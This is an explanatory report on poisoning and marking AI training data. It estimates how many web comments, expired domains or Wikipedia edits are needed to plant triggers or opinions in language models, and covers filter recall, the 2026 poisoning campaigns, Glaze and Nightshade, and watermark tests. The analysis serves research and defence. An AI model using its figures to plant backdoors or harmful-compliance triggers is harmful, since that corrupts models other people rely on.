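Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments left on other people's websites are to be included in a training corpus. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the documents in the data pool for Olmo 3. In a sample of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% contained comments.

They then replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted ones and processed the pages with the Olmo team's tools. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other page furniture, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages that were left. A check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of pages survived all the filtering. The whole chain is

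0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Getting 250 comments into the corpus would therefore take about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of these "attempts" are on pages that have no comments at all. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have any.

Most of the filtering losses are due to the pages themselves, since pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time. Graf and colleagues also had a model repeatedly revise the planted comments in response to the filters' results, but this did not significantly improve survival.

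An attacker would have to try to comment on every page in Common Crawl to reach 0.13% of its documents. The paper compares this figure with Wikipedia's share of the Olmo pool, which is smaller. But a short comment is only about 3.5% of an average page's tokens, so the comments would make up about 0.005% of the crawl's tokens, well below the 0.04% that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply in Olmo 3's training mix.

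### How far to trust 190,000

The estimate leaves out some obstacles. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, for ethical reasons, so their figure holds only if a comment gets past the site's spam protection and is still there when the crawler arrives. They also counted every page with comments as open to an outsider, though in a separate count they found that only 23% of such pages let people post without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to over 800,000.

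The filtering figures come from one public pipeline. Commercial developers may crawl different sites and filter more or less strictly, so the true probability for their models could be much higher or lower than 0.13%.

A bigger problem is that the comments average about 50 tokens, while the documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker needs about 34 times as many comments to match 250 of those documents. The table applies the 0.13% estimate to several possible doses.

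| Dose | Comments in the corpus | Attempts | Attempted pages with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments | 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| As many tokens as 250 gibberish documents | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 220,000 |
| As many tokens as the smallest brand-preference dose in a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 10,400 | 8 million | 270,000 |
| The same share as that dose (0.001%) in Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 1.2 million | 910 million | 31 million |

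The last two rows describe the same experiment, but their figures differ by a factor of more than 100 because nobody knows whether planting a preference in a much larger corpus takes the same amount of text or the same share of the corpus. The Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, so an organised campaign could plausibly manage several million attempts, but hundreds of millions would be much harder.

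The top row also combines results for two different kinds of text. The 0.13% figure is for fluent comments praising a company, while the 250 documents contained gibberish, which filters may treat quite differently.

### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text by having OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages, while gibberish paired with a trigger survived in only 1.2%. In pages meant to teach a model to comply with harmful requests, the content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger only 6.7%. Other triggers survived no more often.

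If a developer rewrote the entire corpus this way, about 21,000 gibberish documents would have to reach the rewriting stage for 250 to survive it. Rewriting is therefore a good defence against this kind of poisoning, which needs the fewest documents. It does much less against one-sided opinions, though ordinary instruction tuning removed most of those from Graf and colleagues' largest model.

Advertisements did not get through, although anyone can buy space on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser opens the page. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents do not become part of the page's text. About 5.6% of slots contained text, but none of it came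 from advertisers.

### Expired links and Wikipedia edits

Earlier research focused on sources that an attacker knows a developer will use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined image collections that consist of captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures afresh. If a domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and put different pictures at the same addresses.

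Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. In a simulated attack on a model trained on LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

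This weakness had a fairly simple remedy. The publisher of a collection can include a hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and users can discard pictures that no longer match. Two of the ten collections in the original study already had hashes, though most download programs ignored them. Six more added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, and the most popular download program now has an option to check them. But the check discards a lot of data. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one older collection, only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

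Wikipedia editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit present when Wikipedia takes a snapshot stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, with a median of 8.2% for other languages. They thought bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

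A far smaller fraction could matter if changing a behaviour takes a fixed number of documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply about 4.3 million documents in Olmo 3's mix, so 250 documents would be about one in 17,000 of them. Wikipedia's small share of the corpus protects a model only against poisoning that needs a large share.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay each snapshot to include editors' corrections. A one-day delay would let editors revert about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

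### The campaigns of 2026

By 2026, people were organising openly to poison AI models. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the Reddit group r/poisonai started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. The group posts absurd false news in the hope that AI models will repeat it. Its best-known success came in June, when the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

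The timing and the product's design suggest that the false answer came from live search, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the claim. The invented death was dated June 7, and Dellinger (2026) reported the false answer on June 25 in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. DuckDuckGo combines current search results with models that Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have already trained. The false answer is good evidence that a few thousand enthusiasts, or fewer, can influence a search summary, but it doesn't show how many posts would change a model's weights.

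The same confusion appears in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking less than 24 hours later, far too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on the page and released it.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, targets model training itself. It gives website owners text and code with deliberate errors to serve to crawlers. Futurism reported that Poison Fountain's members worked for major American AI companies, citing a source who spoke to the technology site The Register. The project's Reddit group had only 306 posts by mid-June, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild*. That study identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI in 25 Reddit communities and classed only 4.6% as data poisoning, a category that excludes most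 posts about altered images.

Some of this material has reached public archives. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. The researchers also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a filtered corpus for pretraining. The archives may contain more documents from undisclosed addresses.

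These 564 documents outnumber the 250 used in the gibberish experiment, but unlike those planted documents, they do not all teach the same response. Their scattered errors are closer to general corruption of the corpus. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, the damage from such corruption shrank smoothly as the corrupted share fell, and a few hundred documents are a tiny share of any modern corpus.

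Visits from crawlers are even weaker evidence that text has entered a training corpus. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, describe a site of randomly generated pages that served more than 600 million requests from bots. The bots may have been collecting pages for purposes other than training, and a developer can still discard whatever they collect.

However, filters may not catch Poison Fountain's code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 66.5% of the samples contained fabricated facts, broken logic or misused programming interfaces, yet 93.6% passed a public set of code filters, which check a file's form rather than its content. Real code passed at almost the same rate, 95.0%.

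None of these reports measures a change in a trained model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that companies filter and review their data before training, which makes a commercial model much harder to poison than a web page. So far, the campaigns have influenced search results and got some documents into public archives.

### What a filter would have to catch

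Suppose that N planted documents get through ordinary curation and the developer applies one more filter, designed to find poison. The filter's recall is the fraction of planted documents that it removes. If 250 are enough to plant the behaviour, fewer than 250 must remain, so

recall > 1 − 250/N

For N = 10,000 this comes to 97.5%. A cautious developer would aim higher, because a dose only slightly above 100 might be enough.

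| Planted documents that arrive | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave no more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | over 99.75% | 99.9% |

A behaviour that needs more documents is easier to stop. If it took 5,000 and someone planted 10,000, removing just over half of them would be enough. But the developer doesn't know how many documents the behaviour needs, or which behaviour someone is trying to plant.

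Some filters come close to the required recall on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% on 19 poisoned collections of images and captions, compared with 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% for three rival filters. At 98.4% recall, 160 of 10,000 planted examples would remain. TraceGuard's recall fell as low as 90% on some collections, which would leave 1,000.

It also removed 5.4% of clean examples on average. At that rate, filtering Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would discard about 209 million clean ones, or some 21,000 for every planted document caught. A developer might accept that loss, since pretraining filters already discard a lot of text, but nobody could check all the rejected documents by hand to find out whether there had been an attack.

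Results for text are much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors of unusual text on poisoned fine-tuning data. Most configurations caught none of the planted examples, and in one set of results the best caught 40%. The planted examples were hard to detect because they resembled ordinary questions and answers on the same subjects.

Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. A filter with 97.5% recall would multiply the number of attempts needed to place the 250 comments by 40, from 190,000 to about 7.7 million, which might deter a hobbyist but perhaps not a government.

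### Checking where text came from

Because planted text can look ordinary, developers may do better to judge text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of a page during text extraction, then filtering them more strictly or leaving them out. Leaving them out would block planted comments without anyone having to recognise them, and should remove little text, since only 3.4% of pages have comments. It would not stop people from planting text on their own sites, and it would work poorly for discussion sites, where users' posts are the content a developer wants.

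Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and distrust recent additions. Carlini and colleagues mention trusting a claim only when it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison more of them. That rule would also remove a lot of accurate text on obscure subjects that few websites cover.

An experiment with an AI agent's memory gives some idea of how source checks compare with content checks. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), 360 fabricated entries made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A content screen rejected none of them, although it caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test. Ranking entries by how trustworthy their source was raised accuracy to 47.5%. In a second collection, the same approach raised accuracy from 32% to 70%, even though about 94% of the entries from untrusted sources were harmless.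 An agent looks up a few entries at a time, whereas a model trains on the whole corpus, so the gains may not be the same size in pretraining.

Website owners can keep some planted text out of a crawl by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post, and removing repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of pages with comments used the publishing system WordPress, so better protection in WordPress would cover most of these pages at once. Deleting a comment after the crawl doesn't help, because the archive keeps its own copy.

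Moderators also have different aims from the people who build a corpus. Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and were blocking 23 million views of spam a day. It took no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire" and so does not generally count as misleading under its rules. That policy is reasonable for human readers, who can recognise a claim about catching rabies from the vice president as a joke. A developer who wants to keep such jokes out of a corpus has to remove them separately.

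## How many altered images does it take to spoil a concept or protect a style?

Some concepts have far more ordinary pictures for planted ones to compete with than others. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) counted about 213,000 training images in Van Gogh's style and only three of one celebrity.

Most of the evidence on altered pictures concerns Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from a group at the University of Chicago. Both change a picture in ways that people barely notice but that affect what a model learns from it. Glaze is meant to stop a model fine-tuned on one artist's work from copying the artist's style, and it has to alter a large share of a very small collection. Nightshade is meant to damage what a general model learns about a concept, such as dogs, and it has to alter only a tiny share of a very large collection.

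### Protecting one artist's style

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, report that a copier can fine-tune an image generator on as few as 20 of an artist's works, in less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. To protect a picture x, Glaze chooses a target style T that differs clearly from the artist's own and makes a version of x in that style, written Ω(x, T). It then searches for a small change δ that minimises

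distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

where Φ converts a picture into the features that an image generator works with, and p limits how visible the change can be. Both versions show the same scene, so their features differ mainly in style, and that is where the change has its effect. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures then associates the artist's name with the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues showed artists original works next to a model's imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. The success rate is the percentage who answered "successful" or "very successful". For Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, the rate was 93.3% when all the pictures were altered and 4.6% when none were.

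Someone copying an artist's style will often have some unaltered pictures. When artists could alter only a quarter of their work, Glaze's success rate was still 87.2%. If protection rose in a straight line with the altered share, the rate would be about 27%. Most of the loss of protection must happen when the altered share falls below 25%, so by this measure Glaze can work even when most of the copied pictures are unaltered.

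Shan and colleagues attribute this to the way image generators blend what they learn. A generator that has learned a style slightly wrong produces slightly wrong pictures, whereas a classifier with a similar error may still choose the right label. Someone copying a style also needs a good imitation, so an incoherent mixture of two styles is a failure for them. Accordingly, the artists who rated the results counted protection as successful even when the imitation was merely poor.

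For each historical artist in the experiment, the fine-tuning set had 24 pictures, and a quarter of that is six. Fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates with 32 pictures in each, so the model processed every picture about 4,000 times. Six altered pictures can have a large effect when the model processes them that often and has few others to learn the style from.

An artist with a lot of unaltered work online can raise the altered share only gradually. If an artist has M works online and adds Y altered ones a year, the altered share after t years is

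tY / (M + tY)

More than 40% of the surveyed artists who already had work online expected to add over a quarter of that amount each year. If an artist added exactly a quarter of that original amount each year and altered all the new work, the altered share would reach 20% after one year and 50% after four.

This calculation assumes that the copier picks works at random. A copier who knows about Glaze can avoid altered works by choosing pictures from before its release in March 2023, and an established artist will usually have more than 20 of those. Replacing old files with altered versions helps only if nobody has kept the originals. Protection depends on the altered share of the copier's own collection, which the artist doesn't control.

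Copiers may not need to fine-tune a model that can already produce the style. According to the Glaze website, the tool has little or no effect on styles already in general models, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's. In the experiment, the success rate for historical artists was only one percentage point below that for living ones, but every imitation came from a model fine-tuned on the altered pictures. A copier who asks the original model for "a river by Van Gogh" doesn't use those pictures.

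### How many pictures teach a general model a style?

Verma and colleagues estimated how many images a general model needs before it can imitate a style or a face. The direct method would be to train many models, each with a different number of pictures of the same concept. By their estimate, this would cost about $10 million for one concept with 100,000 available images, so they compared different concepts in existing models instead.

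They assembled two sets of 400 art styles or artists and two sets of 400 famous people. For each concept, they searched the captions in the training data, then used a classifier to discard images that did not show the concept. They needed the classifier because, on average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a concept contained it. They then generated 1,000 images per concept with three versions of Stable Diffusion, scored their similarity to the training images, and looked for the number of training images at which the scores jumped.

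The jump came between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and the type of concept. An artist with 50 pictures in the corpus is therefore probably safe from a user who only types the artist's name, but not from someone who fine-tunes a model on 20 of them.

Two of the models were trained on a collection of 2.3 billion images and the third on one of 5.85 billion. The collections differ in size by only about 2.5 times, while the estimates vary threefold, so the experiment can't show whether the requirement is a fixed number of images or a fixed share of the collection. It also assumes that a style with 600 images differs from one with 100 only in the number of images, but famous artists may also have more distinctive styles or more accurate captions.

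### Spoiling a concept

Nightshade, by contrast, targets a concept that the general model has usually already learned from ordinary pictures. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed planted samples to make up close to 20% of the training set, according to Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023). In a collection of billions of images, that would be hundreds of millions.

They began with plain mislabelled pairs, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. They tested 121 concepts on four image models, one trained from scratch and three pretrained models that were trained further. People judged whether the models' pictures still matched the prompts. In the model trained from scratch, 500 mislabelled pairs spoiled the concept in 82% of cases, and 1,000 did so in 98%. Spoiling a concept in the pretrained models took 750 to 1,000 pairs, perhaps because they had already learned the concepts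 more thoroughly.

A person checking the data could easily spot such pairs. Shawn Shan, the lead researcher on both tools, calls them "fairly easy to remove" in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023). Nightshade's altered pictures still match their captions to a human viewer, and the researchers optimised them to have more effect on the model. Fewer than 100 of these pictures could spoil a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, which is about a tenth of the number of plain pairs needed.

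The number can be this low because a large image collection covers so many subjects that each gets only a small share of the images, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In the data they examined, over 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the images, and a typical concept had only thousands of training images. A hundred altered pictures are a negligible share of the corpus but can be a few percent of the pictures of one subject.

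Shan and colleagues also found that the number of altered images needed grew with the number of clean images related to the concept, and was about 2% of that number. The table applies this percentage to a collection of 2.3 billion images. All rows except the first extrapolate well beyond the doses described above.

| Ordinary images related to the concept | Altered images needed at 2% | Share of the whole collection |
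|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.000004% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.00004% |
| 213,000 (Van Gogh's style) | about 4,300 | 0.0002% |
| 4.6 million (0.2% of the collection) | 92,000 | 0.004% |

This is the best evidence from image models that topic share can matter more than document count or corpus share. "Fewer than 100" applies to particular concepts in one experiment. By the same rule, a common concept could require tens of thousands of altered images because they would compete with more unaltered images of it, whereas the hidden gibberish response had no such competition.

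But at 2%, the altered pictures are far too few to work by outnumbering the ordinary ones. The critical-mass formula for groups that change their data allows for between one and ten altered examples per ordinary one, whereas Nightshade needs one for every fifty. The formula assumes that all examples have equal influence, but the researchers designed Nightshade's pictures to have an unusually strong influence. Many of the "related" images also show neighbouring concepts, so they may do little to reinforce the concept under attack.

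Shan and colleagues found that poisoning one concept also damaged related ones. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Ben Zhao, who leads the group, describes a "model implosion" in which everything the model produces begins to degrade. According to the magazine, a model with 500 poisoned prompts can produce only random pixels. At 100 pictures per prompt, that would take 50,000 altered pictures, all aimed at suitable concepts.

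### What downloads can and can't show

Many people have at least tried these tools. Glaze had over 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after its release. Claire Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department in 2024, reported 3.75 million. Zhao later counted five million in the first 21 months, and *Poisoning the machine* gives a more recent total of almost seven million. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in five days.

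*AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (University of Cambridge, 2025) gives the latest combined figure for Glaze and Nightshade, almost nine million downloads. Subtracting Glaze's seven million may not give Nightshade's total, because the two figures may come from different dates.

Download counts also don't measure how many altered pictures end up in a training corpus. One person may download each new version, or install the tool and never use it. Others use WebGlaze, an online version that needs no download. The counts don't record how many pictures each person altered, whether they posted them, or whether a developer collected and kept them.

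An invented example shows how much depends on those missing numbers. Suppose one million people each post ten pictures altered with Nightshade, and one in ten of those pictures ends up in a corpus of 5.85 billion. The corpus then contains a million altered pictures, or 0.017% of the total. If they are spread evenly over 20,000 concepts, each concept gets 50. Under the 2% rule, that is enough to spoil only concepts with up to 2,500 related images. If everyone targeted the same 100 concepts, each would get 10,000 altered pictures, enough for concepts with up to 500,000 related images. The effect therefore depends on whether people target the same concepts as well as on how many take part.

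Surveys of artists don't measure how many pictures have been altered either. In the Glaze study, over 88% of the 1,156 artists said they would like to use the tool, and more than 92% were willing to post pictures with its standard level of alteration. But the researchers reached these artists through professional networks, many were already worried about AI, and those who want to use Glaze may not use it on every picture.

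Timing also limits Nightshade's effect. Shan confirmed to The Markup that it works only if someone posts an altered picture and a developer later collects it. It can't change a model that has already finished training. Developers can also keep using image collections from before 2023, although these become less useful for teaching a model about recent events and styles.

### Removing the protection

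The Glaze team tested several ways of weakening its protection before releasing the tool, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) got much worse results for artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists, and gave the tools the best possible conditions by altering all 18 pictures that the copier used for each artist.

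People compared imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones. If protection had no effect, each kind should win half the time. After simple processing with existing software, imitations from protected pictures won more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist, with all three protection tools. Some protection remained for some artists, but for many it made little difference.

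Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to defeat it. Imitations from protected pictures won 30% of the time with an ordinary fine-tuning program slightly different from the original study's. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original results implied at most 10%. Artists can't control which program a copier uses, so protection that depends on such details is hard to rely on.

The two studies asked different people different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The Glaze study asked artists whether protection had succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues paid members of the public to choose between two pictures. Artists may notice flaws that the public would miss, but the public includes potential customers, so its judgement matters to an artist who is losing commissions to imitations.

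The Glaze team confirmed that the new method significantly weakened the first version's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. They said it also often degraded the pictures, particularly faces and textured art, and that its effect varied between artists. They released version 2.1 with stronger protection against it. They objected to what they saw as the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

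That is a reasonable defence of using Glaze against casual copiers, who may not bother to remove the protection. The comparison with antivirus software is weaker, because an antivirus update protects the whole computer, while a new version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that somebody has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues stress that the artist is at a disadvantage, having to act first while the copier can wait for a better method. An artist who posts more work because of Glaze could end up more exposed than before.

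Nightshade has a similar problem. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects altered pictures and removes the alterations. The University of Cambridge reports that it identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. If it also caught 99.98% of the altered pictures in a real corpus, it would miss only two in 10,000, so the corpus would need about 500,000 altered pictures for 100 to go undetected. A developer could not count on that rate, because real pictures may be harder to sort than test pictures and artists may use newer versions of Nightshade.

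If a developer detects the altered pictures and throws them away, Nightshade has worked as a kind of opt-out, which is what many of its users want. The artist gains nothing if the developer instead cleans the pictures and trains on them.

Removing these protections does not seem to require specialised tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can also do it, and that one did better against Mist than a method designed for the purpose.

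### Effects on released models

The Nightshade researchers ran their experiments on copies of models they trained themselves. The experiments show what altered pictures can do once they are in the training data, but not that enough of them have reached the data of any released model. Download counts can't show this, and neither can a bad picture from a commercial image generator, since these models make mistakes without any poisoning.

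The Glaze team tested Scenario, a commercial service that fine-tunes a model on pictures a customer uploads. When they uploaded altered works by 23 artists, reviewers rated the protection successful at least 92% of the time, compared with about 7% for unaltered works. This shows that Glaze could disrupt a real service in 2023. But the researchers supplied all the pictures, and the test affected only the models that Scenario trained on them.

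To show that altered pictures had affected a released general model, researchers would need to know which ones its developer had used, or compare the model with a copy trained without them. Developers could do either, but outsiders usually can't. Artists and publishers who only want to prove that a developer used their work have an easier task, because a mark can leave a measurable trace without spoiling the model's output.

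## How many marked copies must a model see before the owner can prove it?

An owner can add a harmless mark to their work before publishing it, such as a random string of characters, and later test whether a model has learned the mark. About 90 copies of a random string were enough in one very large model. In a small model trained on far more text, 1,000 copies of a made-up passage gave only modest evidence.

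### The test, step by step

Testing a model on an ordinary article proves little. The model may predict the article well because it trained on it or because the article is predictable, and the owner doesn't know how well the model would have predicted it without that training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) recommends a randomly chosen mark, because the owner can compare it with all the other marks that could have been chosen.

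*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes how an owner can test whether a model trained on their documents. The owner generates a random string and adds it to many documents before publishing them. Once the model is available, the owner calculates its loss on the string, which is the logarithm of the string's perplexity. A lower loss means a better prediction. The owner then calculates the loss on many unpublished strings generated the same way. If the model never trained on the published string, that string's loss is equally likely to have any rank, so if it is the r-th lowest among all M strings, the p-value is r/M.

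In an invented example, an owner compares one published string with 999 unpublished ones. The unpublished strings have an average loss of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the published one has a loss of 4.2. None of the 999 has a lower loss, so p = 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If 29 had lower losses, p would be 30/1,000, or 3%. Researchers also report the Z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations, which here is (4.2 − 4.6)/0.1 = −4. If the losses follow a bell curve, a loss that low would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

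The p-value is the chance of a false alarm when the model did not train on the mark. An owner who tests 100 such models and treats any p-value below 5% as proof should expect about five false accusations.

### Random strings and copyright traps

Wei, Wang and Jia first trained models with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens. The evidence grew stronger as they marked more documents, up to about 200. Beyond that it barely improved, because the loss on the mark was already low and can't fall below zero. Longer strings still helped, because averaging over more tokens narrows the spread of losses on the unpublished strings.

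They then put an 80-character string in 256 documents and enlarged the corpus to as much as 12 billion tokens. As the corpus grew, the evidence weakened in the 70-million-parameter model but hardly changed in one with 410 million parameters.

For a much larger test, the researchers used BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained on 341 billion tokens. Its corpus already contained hashes, which they could treat as marks because hashes look random. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times reliably had a Z-score below −2. One hash of the longest kind reached −10 after occurring 12 times, while the shortest kind had to occur more than 100 times to give strong evidence. The 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM had memorised only the most common hashes.

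The figure of 90 is a rough estimate from hashes that happened to be in the corpus, and a Z-score of −2 is weak evidence for a lawsuit. The number of occurrences is also an imperfect measure of the dose. Two frequent hashes left only weak traces, apparently because many of their copies were in the same document and so appeared in few training batches.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens. Each trap was a passage written by another model and repeated at random places in one book. The name comes from the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copiers. The table shows how well the study's best test told published traps from unpublished ones. The score, AUC, is the chance that the test rates a random published trap as more familiar than a random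 unpublished one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Training made two passes over the traps, so 1,000 copies meant 2,000 exposures. The model was trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, even more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the result is more relevant to today's small models than most of the others. The AUC was still rising when training ended. Traps made of less predictable text worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65 for the most predictable.

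Repeating a 100-token trap a thousand times is impractical for most authors because it adds 100,000 tokens to a book, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000.

### How weak traces add up

An owner can put a different trap in each of many books and combine the results. Suppose the test scores for published and unpublished traps follow bell curves of equal width, and publication shifts the average by d standard deviations. Then

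AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a shift of about 0.94, and 0.64 to about 0.50. With k independent traps, the expected Z-score is d × √k in size. Reaching 3 would take about 10 traps with 1,000 copies each, or about 36 with 100 copies each. The second plan needs 3,600 copies in total instead of 10,000. These are calculations from the published scores, and an actual test could do better or worse.

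Some language models watermark their output by using a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary, then slightly favouring green tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step. A model that never trained on the watermarked text should therefore predict a green token about 25% of the time. Over N independent predictions, the standard deviation of that share is √(0.25 × 0.75/N), and the share must exceed 25% by about 4.3 standard deviations to give a p-value of 0.00001.

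| Predictions scored | Green share needed for p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 26.8% |
| 225,000 | 25.4% |

A reader would not notice a rise from 25% to 25.4%, but it is very strong evidence when the test covers 225,000 predictions. An owner can therefore detect training on marked copies even when there are too few to visibly change the model's answers.

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes over 14 million tokens of questions and answers. With full access to the model, they got p-values below 0.00001 when 5% of the data (about 700,000 tokens) carried the watermark. They needed about 10% when they could see only the model's written answers. If the owner had kept the exact texts that the developer used, 1% was enough in both cases.

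These shares apply to a small fine-tuning set, and the same shares of a pretraining corpus would be an enormous amount of text. The test also gives false positives if it counts repeated phrases more than once. When the researchers counted repeats in answers written by a model that had never trained on watermarked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰.

Weak traces add up only if the model has learned each one at least slightly, so repetition still matters. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the model has to learn a separate preference for each context, and most contexts are rare. When Sander and colleagues based the list on one preceding token, the typical p-value was around 10⁻⁴⁴. With two tokens it was 10⁻¹⁰, and with four about 0.04, even though all the fine-tuning data carried the watermark.

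### What later experiments changed

The 2024 results left open whether a small amount of watermarked text would leave a trace in pretraining. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 10 billion tokens, including some 750 watermarked documents. One pass over these documents (about 500,000 tokens, or 0.005% of the total) left no detectable trace. Eight passes left a detectable one, and with 16 the result reached the limit of the test, which compared the owner's key with a million random ones. When the researchers continued training an existing model instead, they could not clearly separate marked from unmarked versions.

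Their fine-tuning runs show the effect of repetition in more detail. With only about 94 documents per key in runs of 131 million tokens, the AUC was 0.57 after one pass, 0.65 after two, 0.84 after four and 0.9999 after eight.

They also found that one of their two pretraining keys tended to give high scores even on models that had never trained on marked text. So a test that is accurate on average over many keys can still mislead the owner of a particular key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest trying out keys on such models first.

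Tests that need no mark did better in the same experiment, detecting the documents almost perfectly after one pass. But they require either similar documents that the developer is known not to have used or a set of similar models, and they don't produce a p-value. They also did little better than guessing on Meeus and colleagues' model, whose training corpus was about 300 times larger.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) needed much less text. The data owner picks a secret prompt and a random response, then publishes computer-optimised texts that teach a model the response without containing it. The test counts how many of the response's tokens are among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, each response token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20 by luck. For a five-token response, one match gives a p-value of about 0.2%, and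 two give about one in 600,000.

A test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ across four secrets. The marked texts made up less than 0.005% of the training data, or under 500,000 tokens. In smaller tests, further training on a billion clean tokens did not reduce the number of matches.

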